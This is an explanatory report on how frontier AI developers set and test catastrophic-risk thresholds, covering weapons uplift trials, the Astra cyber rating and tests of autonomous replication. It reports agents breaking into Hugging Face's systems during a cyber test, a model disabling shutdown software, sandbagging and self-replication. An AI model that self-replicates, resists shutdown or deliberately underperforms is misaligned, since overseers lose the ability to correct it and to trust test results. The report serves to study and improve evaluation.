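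Microsoft gives a model with frontier-level scores a deeper assessment, which includes elicitation. The evaluators have to record their assumptions, their method and any doubts about whether the method works. Experts independent of the development team decide whether to involve outsiders, who may run their own tests or only review Microsoft's. Microsoft can also consider factors beyond the model, such as the help people could already get elsewhere and the obstacles society puts in an attacker's way.

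The evaluators then rate the model on each tracked ability, before Microsoft adds any mitigations. These are the levels for weapons and cyberattacks:

| Level | CBRN weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Low | The model doesn't respond, or gives only public information | The model helps to gather public information but can't meaningfully plan or carry out an attack |
| Medium | It gives an expert some help with a known threat | It helps a low-skilled person with simple attacks such as phishing, by partly automating tasks like choosing targets |
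| High | It gives an expert meaningful help with a novel threat, or a person with a general technical education meaningful help with a known one | It gives a person of low to medium skill meaningful help with highly disruptive attacks |
| Critical | It gives an expert meaningful help with a highly dangerous novel threat, or makes a known threat much easier for a low-skilled person | It gives a low-skilled person meaningful help in finding and exploiting major flaws, or lets a well-resourced expert carry out novel attacks on hardened targets |

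Microsoft's weapons rating rises when a model helps less skilled people or helps with worse weapons. But no level covers a model that gives experts a great deal of help with a known threat. The medium level describes only "some assistance", and the high level covers experts only if the threat is novel. Medium is the nearest fit, and Microsoft can release a medium model under its ordinary rules. Readers who worry more about trained scientists than about novices therefore can't assume that a medium-rated model gives experts only limited help.

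If a model is rated high or critical, Microsoft has to add protections before release. For a model rated high, tighter security should stop most criminal groups and dishonest employees from stealing it. For a critical model, Microsoft says that security practices still need more work and investment. Other protections address misuse by customers, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring for abuse and releasing it to trusted users first.

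Microsoft then rates the model again. The new rating has to be low or medium, and Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it can't reduce the risk that far. Senior executives or their delegates make the final decision, based on a written case that the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk.

### A low rating for a model that won't answer

Microsoft's lowest level for weapons capability includes a model that "does not respond" to queries about developing and delivering a CBRN attack. Read literally, this covers a model that has the relevant information but refuses to give it, as well as one that lacks the information.

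Counting refusals toward a lower rating makes sense after mitigation, because refusal training is one of the protections and Microsoft wants to know whether the protected product still gives dangerous help. But Microsoft uses the rating before mitigation to decide how strong the protections have to be. If a model gets a low pre-mitigation rating just because it refuses, Microsoft will protect it less heavily against theft, even though a thief could train the refusals away.

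Microsoft probably doesn't intend this. It wants evaluators to use fine-tuning and tools to bring out a model's full ability, and an evaluator who did so properly would notice that the model was knowledgeable. But Microsoft's description of elicitation doesn't mention removing refusals. The assessment behind the first rating can also include the effect of "potential system-level mitigations", which makes "before mitigation" harder to interpret.

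The cyber levels in the same document are better worded. A model rated low there "cannot meaningfully plan or execute a cyberattack", which is a statement about ability. OpenAI's companion document on legal requirements also defines its lowest weapons tier by how little the model's capabilities add to public information or to an expert's work. One example for that tier is step-by-step guidance with specific parameters. A product tester would probably count such an answer as a serious failure, but in OpenAI's scheme it can be consistent with the lowest level of risk.

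Model M's 100 weapons prompts produced 94 failures. Even if those were all refusals, and the six successful answers contained only public information, the product report would not be enough to place Model M at Microsoft's "low" level, because nobody has tried to find out what the model can do.

A risk officer who receives a low rating should ask whether it applies to the model before or after mitigation, and whether the evaluators first removed the model's refusals. The most convincing support for the rating would be a list of essential tasks that the model kept failing even when evaluators did their best to help it. Microsoft gives such a list as an example of what it could publish alongside a model.

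### Setting the line on capability, outcome or risk

Companies' thresholds differ partly because they are based on different things. The Frontier Model Forum notes several ways to set one. A capability threshold identifies a specific ability that matters to a threat scenario without effective mitigation. A company can also base a threshold on an outcome it wants to prevent, or on the amount of risk it will accept.

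OpenAI's thresholds are mainly about capability, so evaluators can test for an ability before release without guessing how many people would misuse it. But the company may have chosen the wrong ability, or one that stops mattering as technology changes. A model with the ability also won't necessarily lead to harm, because an attacker needs much more than a model.

Meta starts by listing catastrophic outcomes, then works out scenarios that could lead to them. It rates a model as high risk if releasing it could substantially contribute to any of those scenarios. Meta argues that thresholds based on outcomes should last longer, because the catastrophes worth preventing change more slowly than the abilities of AI models. If a future model made one of the listed catastrophes possible in an unexpected way, Meta could add a scenario without changing the threshold.

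But nobody can test a catastrophe directly, so Meta still has to simulate scenarios and test for the abilities they require. The hardest judgment is now what counts as contributing "substantially". That is hard for outsiders to check because Meta keeps the detailed steps of its scenarios private for security reasons. Meta also acknowledges that it can't anticipate every scenario.

A risk threshold would set the highest acceptable probability of a given amount of harm. For example, a company might accept no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that its model contributes to an attack killing 1,000 people. This kind of threshold is closest to what the public cares about, and anyone could see if the company later relaxed it.

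It is very hard to work out whether a model meets such a limit. Suppose a model raises an attacker's chance of success from 1% to 3%. If ten people try every year, the model causes one extra successful attack every five years on average. If one person tries every ten years, that falls to one every 500 years. Evaluators can try to measure the change from 1% to 3% with harmless substitute tasks, but they can't learn how many people want to commit mass murder by testing the model.

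According to the Frontier Model Forum, companies' frameworks typically use two types of threshold in sequence, beginning with an "enabling capability". Google, for example, first assesses whether a model has reached a critical capability level. If it has, Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, considering the safeguards, the scale of the release and how often people have attempted similar misuse. A statement that a Google model poses an "acceptable" risk could therefore mean either that the model lacks the capability or that it has the capability and Google trusts the safeguards.

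### A model that refused more and was more dangerous

An attack success rate (ASR) estimates how often harmful requests succeed, and a content severity score describes a single answer. A threshold finding is a judgment about a whole task and a class of people. The finding is yes or no, even at a company with four levels, because a single threshold separates models that can be sold under the ordinary rules from those that need more protection.

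The two kinds of testing also combine results differently. In product harm testing, many harmless answers lower the average, but a model crosses the capability threshold if it could substantially contribute to just one of Meta's scenarios, however harmless it is in the others.

A model can do better on product harm tests and still get a worse catastrophic-risk rating, as happened with OpenAI's Astra. OpenAI reported on September 1, 2026 that Astra refused 91.5% of cyberattack requests in a set of jailbreak tests, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. The share that got through therefore fell from 41% to 8.5%, and a product tester could fairly call Astra nearly five times better. Yet OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, up from "High" for Sol. Both findings can be right, because attackers would find it harder to get Astra's help but would gain much more from it.

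The rating did not depend on a single score. Astra got 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the answers in training. OpenAI then built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led trials, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

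OpenAI acted before it had all this evidence. On August 7, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company couldn't rule out the Critical level and was pausing any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company's largest planned training run was still on hold. Another cause of that delay was that OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber test. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company confirmed the Critical rating on September 1 and released Astra two days later with stronger safeguards. It planned to give only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber abilities at first.

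Being unable to rule out that a model has reached a capability threshold is different from finding that it has. OpenAI explains that some of its tests can show that a model is below a threshold, but that a high score on them doesn't establish that the model is above it. It has sometimes treated a model as above a threshold because it couldn't show that the model was below it. This caution is sensible, but it means that a company's announcement about a threshold may reflect the limits of its tests as much as the abilities of its model.

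The episode also shows how hard it is to check whether a company has kept a commitment. At the Critical level, OpenAI's framework requires it to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI paused some work on Astra and continued other work under tighter controls. Whether this fulfilled the commitment depends on when Astra counted as Critical and when the new controls met a Critical standard, and outsiders have little information about either.

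### Vague words and a young science

The main criticism of thresholds is that they are too vague to hold anyone to. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

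Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Stelling and colleagues found that thresholds often rely on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Most companies also qualify important steps, including pausing development, with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". Some revisions weakened earlier commitments without clear justification. Several companies measure their risk against competitors', as Google and Microsoft partly do, and the researchers warn that this could lower standards across the industry.

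Stelling and colleagues prefer pairs of measurable conditions. In an invented example, if more than 20% of novices complete a certain practice task with the model's help, then its safeguards must withstand 500 hours of attempts by skilled testers to get past them. The company would also have to explain why safeguards of that strength keep the risk within its stated limit.

The percentages measure what companies have written down, so a company that tests carefully but describes its testing badly would score poorly. A score of 34% doesn't mean that a company is doing a third of what safety requires. The scores also predate the 2026 versions of the Microsoft, Google and Anthropic frameworks. The scoring criteria come from an earlier proposal by Siméon Campos and colleagues, and Campos also co-wrote the study.

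Developers say the science of evaluation is too young for fixed numbers. Microsoft says it chose qualitative thresholds because they offer flexibility while understanding of frontier risks is still developing. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". Meta calls evaluation "a nascent science" and doesn't commit to a fixed set of tests. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) also describes cyber-risk thresholds as difficult to set and evaluate.

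The study's figures partly support this reply. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company adopting the best practice found at any of the twelve would score 75% on governance, which includes audits and who makes decisions, but only 28% on risk analysis and evaluation, which includes thresholds. Companies could therefore improve their governance a great deal by copying one another, but they would find much less good practice to copy on thresholds.

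Astra's test results are another argument against fixed numbers. If OpenAI had set its Critical threshold at a score of 90% on ExploitBench, a much weaker model that had seen the answers could have crossed it. Numbers work better where the ability has a natural unit. Microsoft's thresholds for autonomy, for example, refer to hours or days of human work.

Even so, the reply doesn't justify keeping every number private. OpenAI says it decides in advance which test results would indicate that a model may have reached a threshold. Google sets "alert thresholds", which can draw on test results, to warn that a model may soon reach a critical level. Companies could publish markers like these for each model and explain any later change, while leaving the final judgment to experts. They might have to withhold a few details that would help an attacker, but these rarely include the cutoff score for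 a test.

Suppose that Model M's maker announces that the model doesn't give novices "meaningful uplift", and that in a trial 10% of novices finish a practice task without the model and 16% finish it with the model's help. Evaluators could disagree about whether a gain of six percentage points is meaningful, and the word is too vague to settle the disagreement. If the maker had announced beforehand that a gain of five points would count as meaningful, it would now have to add safeguards or explain publicly why it had changed its mind.

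## How to measure what a model adds to a novice's ability

To measure how much a model helps novices, researchers run something much like a drug trial. They give some participants the model and others only the internet, then compare what the two groups achieve. In a hypothetical trial of Model M, 16% of novices finished the practice task with the model and 10% finished without it, so the model's uplift was six percentage points.

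A reported "uplift" may not come from such a comparison. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards, points out that companies define the word differently. OpenAI, for example, has used it for improvements from one model version to the next, measured without human participants.

To run an uplift study, researchers define a novice, fix the task and the baseline, and decide in advance what result will count as uplift. They then assign people to groups, and experts who don't know who used the model grade the results. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, July 2026) describes how Amazon and an outside firm, Nemesys Insights, did all this for four kinds of weapon.

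### Amazon's study, step by step

Amazon's novices for the chemical weapons scenario needed at least one college-level course in chemistry or a related subject but could not have finished a degree in one. These limits excluded people who couldn't act on the model's advice and people who might not need it. The nuclear participants needed no background, because their scenario was about smuggling material, which no ordinary degree course teaches. Amazon invited more than 7,000 people, of whom over 2,000 registered, and ended up with 527 usable participants.

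Students who answer an advertisement are still a rough substitute for terrorists. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, notes that researchers can't recruit terrorists, so they have to guess which characteristics matter most. Amazon's participants probably had the right level of scientific knowledge, but they had no reason to be as persistent as someone who had spent a year planning an attack.

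Each participant received a scenario with a fixed target, weapon and budget, and a profile of the attacker they were to play. They had one six-hour session to write a plan covering everything from obtaining materials to carrying out the attack. The goal in the chemical, biological and radiological scenarios was to harm at least 100 people, and in the nuclear one it was to obtain material and move it abroad. Nobody carried out any part of a plan, so the study could measure only how good the plans looked to experts. Gupta and colleagues call this the study's most fundamental limitation.

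Participants without the model served as the baseline and could use an ordinary search engine. But the baseline in Amazon's threshold includes all public tools, and the measured uplift would probably have been smaller if these participants had also had a free open-weight model.

The researchers divided the participants for each kind of weapon into three groups, and tried to spread experience with language models evenly among them:

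- The crossover group wrote a plan without the model on the first day and revised it with the model on the second.
- The control group wrote a plan without the model and didn't return for the second day.
- The treatment group wrote a plan with the model from the start.

Gupta and colleagues measure two kinds of uplift. Generative uplift is what the model adds for someone who starts with nothing, measured by comparing the treatment group's plans with all the first-day plans from the other two groups. Revisionist uplift is the difference between the crossover group's revised plans and the same people's first drafts. For at least one kind of weapon, the two moved significantly in opposite directions. The revisionist comparison is weaker because nobody revised a plan without the model, so some of any improvement may come from a second look and four more hours of work.

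Two technical experts judged the science in each plan, and two operational experts judged matters such as whether the security forces would step in. Another expert joined if the scores were far apart. None of the experts knew which plans had involved the model, and facilitators removed giveaways such as "the LLM told me" before the judging.

The paper's counts of these experts don't match. The method section lists 46 technical and 32 operational experts, 78 in all, but the conclusion gives 67, probably because the larger total counts some people twice. The paper mentions that the radiological and nuclear experts were largely the same people, and if all 11 on each list were the same, counting them once would give 67. The group sizes also add up to 531 participants, not 527, which the paper doesn't explain. Neither discrepancy is big enough to affect the findings much.

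Finally, Gupta and colleagues decided to count uplift as material only if, on at least one measure, the difference was statistically significant at the 5% level and at least 10% of the measure's range. Both conditions had to hold for generative uplift and for revisionist uplift. On a scale from 0% to 100%, such as the judged chance that one stage of the plan would work, the average therefore had to rise by at least ten percentage points.

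The rule needs both conditions because a gain of half a point could be statistically significant in a very large study but too small to matter, while a gain of 20 points in a small study could be luck. The researchers also made the significance test stricter to account for the number of comparisons. Without that correction, a study that checks 20 measures at the 5% level will find an average of one "significant" difference even if the model has no effect.

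The 10% threshold suits some measures better than others. If a model raised the estimated chance of mass casualties from 1% to 9%, most people would be alarmed, but the eight-point gain would fall below the threshold.

### Expert-level help with four weapons, uplift with one

Amazon ran the study on a frontier model before release. The experts scored the plans and also rated whether the model taught as well as an experienced teacher with a relevant PhD. Gupta and colleagues had set a criterion of at least 10% at that level.

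| Weapon | Rated expert-level or better | Material uplift | Judged chance of delivering the weapon | Minimum for "reliable", from past cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | No | 11% | 55% |
| Biological | 19% | No | 7% | 26% |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes | 23% | 7% |
| Nuclear (smuggling material) | 26% | No | 8% | 17% |

The model met the expert-level criterion for all four weapon types, but the study confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. The count of expert-level plans included only those written with the model, so we can't tell from it how many people with a search engine would have done as well. Experts gave top ratings to almost the same share of chemical and radiological plans, so someone who relied on that count alone would have considered the two equally worrying.

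Another of the study's criteria was even weaker. A program checked whether the model had given scientific instruction by looking for at least one instructional word, such as "steps", and at least one scientific word, such as "gram". A bread recipe would pass this check. At least 96% of the model-assisted plans passed it for every weapon.

Amazon's threshold also requires the novice to succeed reliably. Gupta and colleagues based the standard for "reliably" on the share of known plots in which the attackers got as far as using the weapon or, for nuclear smuggling, the share of known thefts in which nobody recovered the material. Oddly, this means a model can pass with a lower score for weapons that past attackers more often failed to use. Plotters used radiological weapons in only three of 42 plots, so a model needs a score of just 7% to count as reliable there, compared with 55% for chemical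 weapons. Gupta and colleagues also set a separate minimum for mass casualties in much the same way, and both the radiological and the chemical plans exceeded it.

Before wider release, Amazon responded to the radiological finding by adding adversarial examples to the model's training and updating its content filters. It then repeated the test and found that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds, although the paper gives no figures for the retest. The result suggests that the model with these safeguards gives novices less help, but not that it has lost the underlying ability.

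Gupta and colleagues don't name the model. It may have been Amazon's Nova 2.0 Lite, for which Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026) reported a similar result in January, in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon’s Frontier Model Safety Framework*. Nemesys Insights ran both studies, and both found uplift only for radiological weapons. But the Nova study had nearly 800 participants rather than 527, and Amazon responded with better filters and more monitoring, with no mention of retraining. The reports may describe overlapping work or two models with the same weakness, so the 527-person results aren't reliable evidence about Nova 2.0 Lite.

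Nova 2.0 Lite's report concludes that the model is below Amazon's overall weapons threshold and that the chemical, biological and nuclear results confirm "the effectiveness of our existing safety systems". That wording suggests that participants used the model with its safeguards on, in which case refusals may have kept the uplift down. A lack of biology knowledge is unlikely to explain the low uplift by itself, since Nova 2.0 Lite scored 29% on a difficult virology troubleshooting test, where expert virologists average 22%.

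### Better answers on a computer, no clear gain in the laboratory

Two other studies, both from February 2026, seem to contradict each other. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found a large uplift on work done at a computer. They tested 57 biology novices using eight sets of difficult questions and exercises. Ten, from subjects such as philosophy and English, alternated between working with and without models. The other 47 could program, and most did one longer task, either with or without models.

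Zhang and colleagues report that accuracy was about 5% for novices with only the internet and over 17% for those with models. Novices with models were therefore about three and a half times as accurate, which is a large gain, although most of their answers were still wrong. The paper's abstract says they were 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of getting it right divided by the chance of getting it wrong, so an accuracy of 5% means odds of 5 to 95. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18%.

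On three of the four question sets with an expert score, the novices with models also beat the experts. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time, so this doesn't show that the novices had become as capable as experts.

The abstract also says that 89.6% of participants "reported little difficulty" in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The main text says, more carefully, that these participants gave no indication of difficulty. The figure comes from an automated analysis of what they wrote, so someone who never mentioned the safeguards would count as having had no trouble with them. Still, the figure is consistent with the high attack success rates that other researchers measured on weapons prompts in models of about the same age.

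*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with novices in a real laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience attempted tasks that model parts of the work of making a virus. They had equipment and materials, but no instruction in the techniques. Half could use models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other half had only the internet.

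The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

Some of the other results favoured the models. Of the participants who had models, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. They also did better on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. In an analysis added after the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that the models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (a lower success rate) to 2.62 (a considerably higher one).

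| | Zhang and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57 | 153 |
| Work | Questions and exercises on a computer | Hands-on laboratory tasks |
| Time | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks | 39 sessions of four hours |
| Models | Mostly from the first half of 2025 | Mostly from the first half of 2025 |
| Safeguards | In place | Safety classifiers off |
| Measure of success | Accuracy | Completing all three core tasks |
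| Success without models | About 5% | 6.6% |
| Success with models | Over 17% | 5.2% |

### Why the two studies differ

Neither the models' age nor their safeguards explain the gap. Both groups of novices used mostly the same generation of models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models used in the laboratory had their safety classifiers switched off, which should have made them more helpful.

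The kind of work explains much more of the difference between the two studies. Zhang and colleagues' participants could often copy a model's answer into the answer box. Participants in the laboratory study had to keep their samples sterile and notice when cells looked unhealthy, which is hard to learn from text. Both laboratory groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Over the eight weeks, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped.

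Biologists call this practical know-how tacit knowledge, and many people find it reassuring that a chatbot can't easily pass it on. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), of the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, argue that it offers less protection than it seems to. They say novices can learn basic laboratory skills within weeks, although expert judgment takes years. The trial by Hong and colleagues partly supports them. More than half of the people with only the internet managed to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult without a mentor.

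Some failures came from choosing the wrong materials rather than from a lack of practical skill. In one of the core tasks, participants first had to choose materials, which they could do on a computer, and the models often gave wrong advice about the choice. The original analysis counted 56 people with models as having asked for the right materials. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found from the participants' notebooks that many had asked for several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used the right materials and method in their final attempt. Twelve people completed the task, so the success rate among those who had chosen correctly may have been as high as 41%.

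Bad advice was therefore a bigger obstacle than the trial's main result suggests, and better models can remove it. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, and they expect that future trials could find more uplift, so the 2025 result is a poor guide to what a novice could do with a current model.

The two studies also define success differently. Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy across many separate tasks, whereas Hong and colleagues' main outcome required success at three tasks. A model that helps people grow cells hardly changes that outcome if nearly everyone still fails another required task. This bottleneck problem is a reason to report progress on each step as well as the final result.

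The measured benefit of a model also depends on what resources the control group has. In one of Zhang and colleagues' longer exercises, every participant received the key research paper on the subject, and the models' advantage disappeared, with average scores of 58% without models and 53% with them. The researchers had accidentally left out part of the instructions, so this result is shaky, but it suggests that models may help with such a task mainly by finding and explaining the right source.

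### How many novices a study needs

The trial by Hong and colleagues was large for its field but had little statistical power, which is the chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. They had planned for about 19% of participants to finish the core tasks without models and 40% with them. So few people finished in either group that the trial could reliably detect only a very large improvement. If the models had doubled the odds of finishing, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it.

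Low power doesn't fully explain the gap between the studies, though. If the models had multiplied the odds of success by 4.16, as they did in Zhang and colleagues' study, about 23% of the people with models (17 or 18 people) should have finished. Only four did. Models of that generation therefore probably helped novices much less with this laboratory work than with questions on a screen. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, expresses "some confidence there was not a large effect". *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work.

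Model M's maker faces the same problem. If its trial had 100 novices in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the gain of six percentage points would run from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 15. The company could truthfully announce that it had found no significant uplift, even though the result is compatible with the model more than doubling the success rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 10% to 16%, the company would need nearly 500 people in each group.

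Few laboratories could host a thousand beginners. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes a pilot with ten participants, says that seeking statistical power "does not make sense for uplift studies". It recommends describing in detail how AI changes what people do. Such descriptions, like the reanalysis of the participants' notebooks, help show where a model helps. But a company still has to decide whether its model has crossed a threshold. If its study is too small to rule out a dangerous amount of uplift, the company should say so and not treat "no significant difference" as a pass.

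A marginal result can still be informative if people expected something different. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters and biology experts to predict the outcome of Hong and colleagues' trial. The median forecast was that 12% of participants would finish without models and 27% with them. The virologists were the least accurate, predicting 30% and 40%.

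The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would, by accident or on purpose, cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. After seeing the trial's results, they lowered their median estimate from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said it would rise to 0.7% if a later trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with models and only 5% without. These are opinions, but they give a rough idea of how much a finding about uplift should change an estimate of catastrophic risk. Even a fivefold uplift in the laboratory would only about double the forecasters' initial estimate, since an attacker would still have to do many things that the trial didn't cover.

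### Whether experts benefit first

Some critics argue that novice studies reveal danger too late. A trained biologist knows what to ask, can often spot a wrong answer and may need help with only one difficult step, so experts should benefit from a better model well before beginners do. A company that waits for novices to succeed might release several models that are already dangerous when experts use them. Some past attackers had scientific training. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members with advanced degrees, and the FBI concluded that a US Army biodefence researcher had sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

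Both February studies contain evidence that novices leave much of a model's ability unused. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone scored 49% on a set of molecular biology questions, while novices using models scored 25%. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the people with models never uploaded a picture to them, although doing so might have helped them find out what was going wrong. Someone with more experience could presumably get more out of the same model.

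Gupta and colleagues give two reasons for leaving experts out. The first is that experts can already plan an attack, so including them would inflate the measured uplift. This isn't convincing, because comparing two groups that both include experts would subtract what the experts could already do. If anything, including experts might make the measured uplift too low, since people who are already good at a task have less room to improve.

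Their second reason is that safety frameworks mostly focus on whether a model enables people who couldn't otherwise pose a threat. Amazon's threshold does, but Microsoft's also covers help to experts, which a novice study can't test.

A better defence of novice studies is that novices far outnumber experts. Suppose that one person in a million would attempt a mass killing with a biological weapon if it seemed possible, and that a country has 200 million novices and 200,000 trained biologists. That makes 200 potential attackers among the novices and 0.2 among the biologists. If a model adds 0.1 percentage points to a novice's chance of success and 20 points to a biologist's, it adds 0.2 expected successful attacks by novices, five times the 0.04 it adds by biologists.

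This explains why novice uplift would be serious once it arrived, but it doesn't answer the objection about timing. As long as a model adds nothing to a novice's chances, all of the added risk in this example comes from the biologists. The assumption that both groups are equally likely to contain a murderer is also only a guess. It makes sense to test both groups and report the results separately.

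Studies of experts are harder to run than studies of novices. According to a METR post (2026) by one of the laboratory trial's authors, experts are harder to recruit, success at original research is hard to define, and the work needs closer oversight because it is more dangerous. The post recommends starting pilot studies now. Experts also differ widely in experience, but researchers could reduce that problem by having each expert do one task with the model and a similar one without it.

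Slow trials do the most damage if a company waits for their results before acting. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out during it. METR's post therefore suggests running such trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that companies use for each release, and building safeguards before any trial shows that they are needed. It adds that this only works if a company can tighten its safeguards after release. A company can't take back an open-weight model if a trial later shows that it needs stronger safeguards.

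## How to test for autonomous replication and loss of control

Novice trials compare people who have a model with people who don't, so they don't test what a model does on its own. Product tests don't help much either. Suppose a company asks an AI agent to keep a slow website running over a weekend. The agent rents a second server, copies some files to it, opens an account and sets a program to restart after a crash. System administrators routinely do all of these things. But if the files include the agent's own model, the agent has made a second copy of itself that the company may not know about.

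Nobody in this example made a harmful request, so an attack success rate can't measure the failure. Every line the agent wrote would probably score 0 on a severity scale for text. The failure depends on the sequence of actions and whether anyone permitted them, so a tester has to give the model tools and time, record everything it does, and compare that record with its permissions.

### Ability and tendency

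Evaluators need to know whether a model can do something dangerous and whether it does so unprompted. These questions call for different tests:

| | Ability | Tendency |
|---|---|---|
| What evaluators ask for | The dangerous task itself, in a closed environment | Some other task, with an opportunity to misbehave |
| Help and safeguards | As much help as possible, safeguards off | The conditions of actual use, then looser ones |
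| What they report | The best result | The rate over all runs |
| Why a clean result may mislead | Poor elicitation, or the model held back | Too few runs, no real temptation, or the model recognised the test |

One clear success is strong evidence that a model can do something. To judge whether the model tends to do it, a decision-maker also needs to know how often it happens and under what conditions, because one case proves only that it can happen. For example, the finding that DeepSeek's latest model could disable software meant to shut it down is evidence of tendency only if the testers hadn't told the model to do so.

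A model that can replicate but never does so unprompted is still dangerous if a criminal steals it and tells it to replicate. If a model keeps trying to replicate and failing, it is less dangerous for now, but the attempts give its developer an early warning.

Both kinds of test assume that the model behaves normally during testing, but a low score on a replication test may mean that the model deliberately did worse than it could. Shanghai AI Lab checked for this behavior, called "sandbagging". In its wider assessment of deception and scheming, most models stayed in the safe zone, but some reasoning models reached the warning zone.

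### Splitting replication into smaller tasks

Autonomous replication is too long a task for a single pass-or-fail result to reveal much. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, therefore divides it into four parts in *RepliBench* (Black, Stickland and colleagues, 2025): obtaining money and computing power, getting hold of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), setting up a copy on another computer, and keeping it running. The team wrote 20 families of tasks and tested five models on them.

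The best of the five models, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on nine when only the hardest versions of the tasks counted. The models could rent computers from cloud providers, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to build a copy that would last. Black and colleagues concluded that none of the models posed a credible threat of replicating.

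Those scores counted a task as passed if any of ten attempts worked, so a model that succeeds on only 7% of attempts would pass about half the time. Suppose an agent has a 7% chance of completing each of the four parts on any one try, and all tries are independent. It would complete all four about once in 40,000 times with one try at each part, and about 7% of the time with ten. Which figure is more realistic depends largely on whether a failed attempt would alert somebody.

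According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, models' success rate on the institute's replication tests rose from about 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, although the tasks were simplified versions of what a model would face on the open internet.

Shanghai AI Lab tests the whole replication process, from start to finish, by checking whether an agent can set up a complete, working replica of itself on other machines without human supervision. The replica includes the weights, the application code and the software they need to run. Of the 18 models it had tested by July 2025, most were in the green zone, which allows routine release with monitoring. Some reasoning models were in the yellow zone, which calls for stronger protections and a controlled release. None reached the red zone, where development or release should stop.

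Testing the whole act doesn't require assuming that a model that can do each part separately can also combine them. AISI's approach is better for identifying which part the model can't do, and therefore what to watch for in the next model.

Anyone can download the weights of 13 of the 18 models in the Shanghai study, so those models wouldn't have to steal their weights to replicate. But the models that need the least hardware tend to be the least capable. Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a good home computer, scored 4.9% on GAIA, a test of multi-step tasks that require tools. OpenAI's o4-mini, whose weights are private, scored 61.2%.

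Most of these results come from models well over a year old, so they are better evidence of which steps are hard than of what current models can do.

### What a time horizon of 27 hours means

More recent evidence comes from a general measure of how long a task a model can handle. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task that it completes half the time. METR also publishes an 80% horizon. Task length is measured by how long people take, and the model itself may finish much faster.

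In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure had been about an hour in March 2025 and was doubling about every 3.6 months.

METR finds the horizon by fitting a curve to the successes and failures. In its simplest form, the curve is:

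odds of success = (h / t)^b

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 27 hours and, for illustration, b is 1, the 80% horizon is 27/4 hours, or just under seven, because an 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1. A 99% success rate means odds of 99 to 1, so the 99% horizon is only about 16 minutes. The model would have a 10% chance on a task of 243 hours, if the curve still held at that length.

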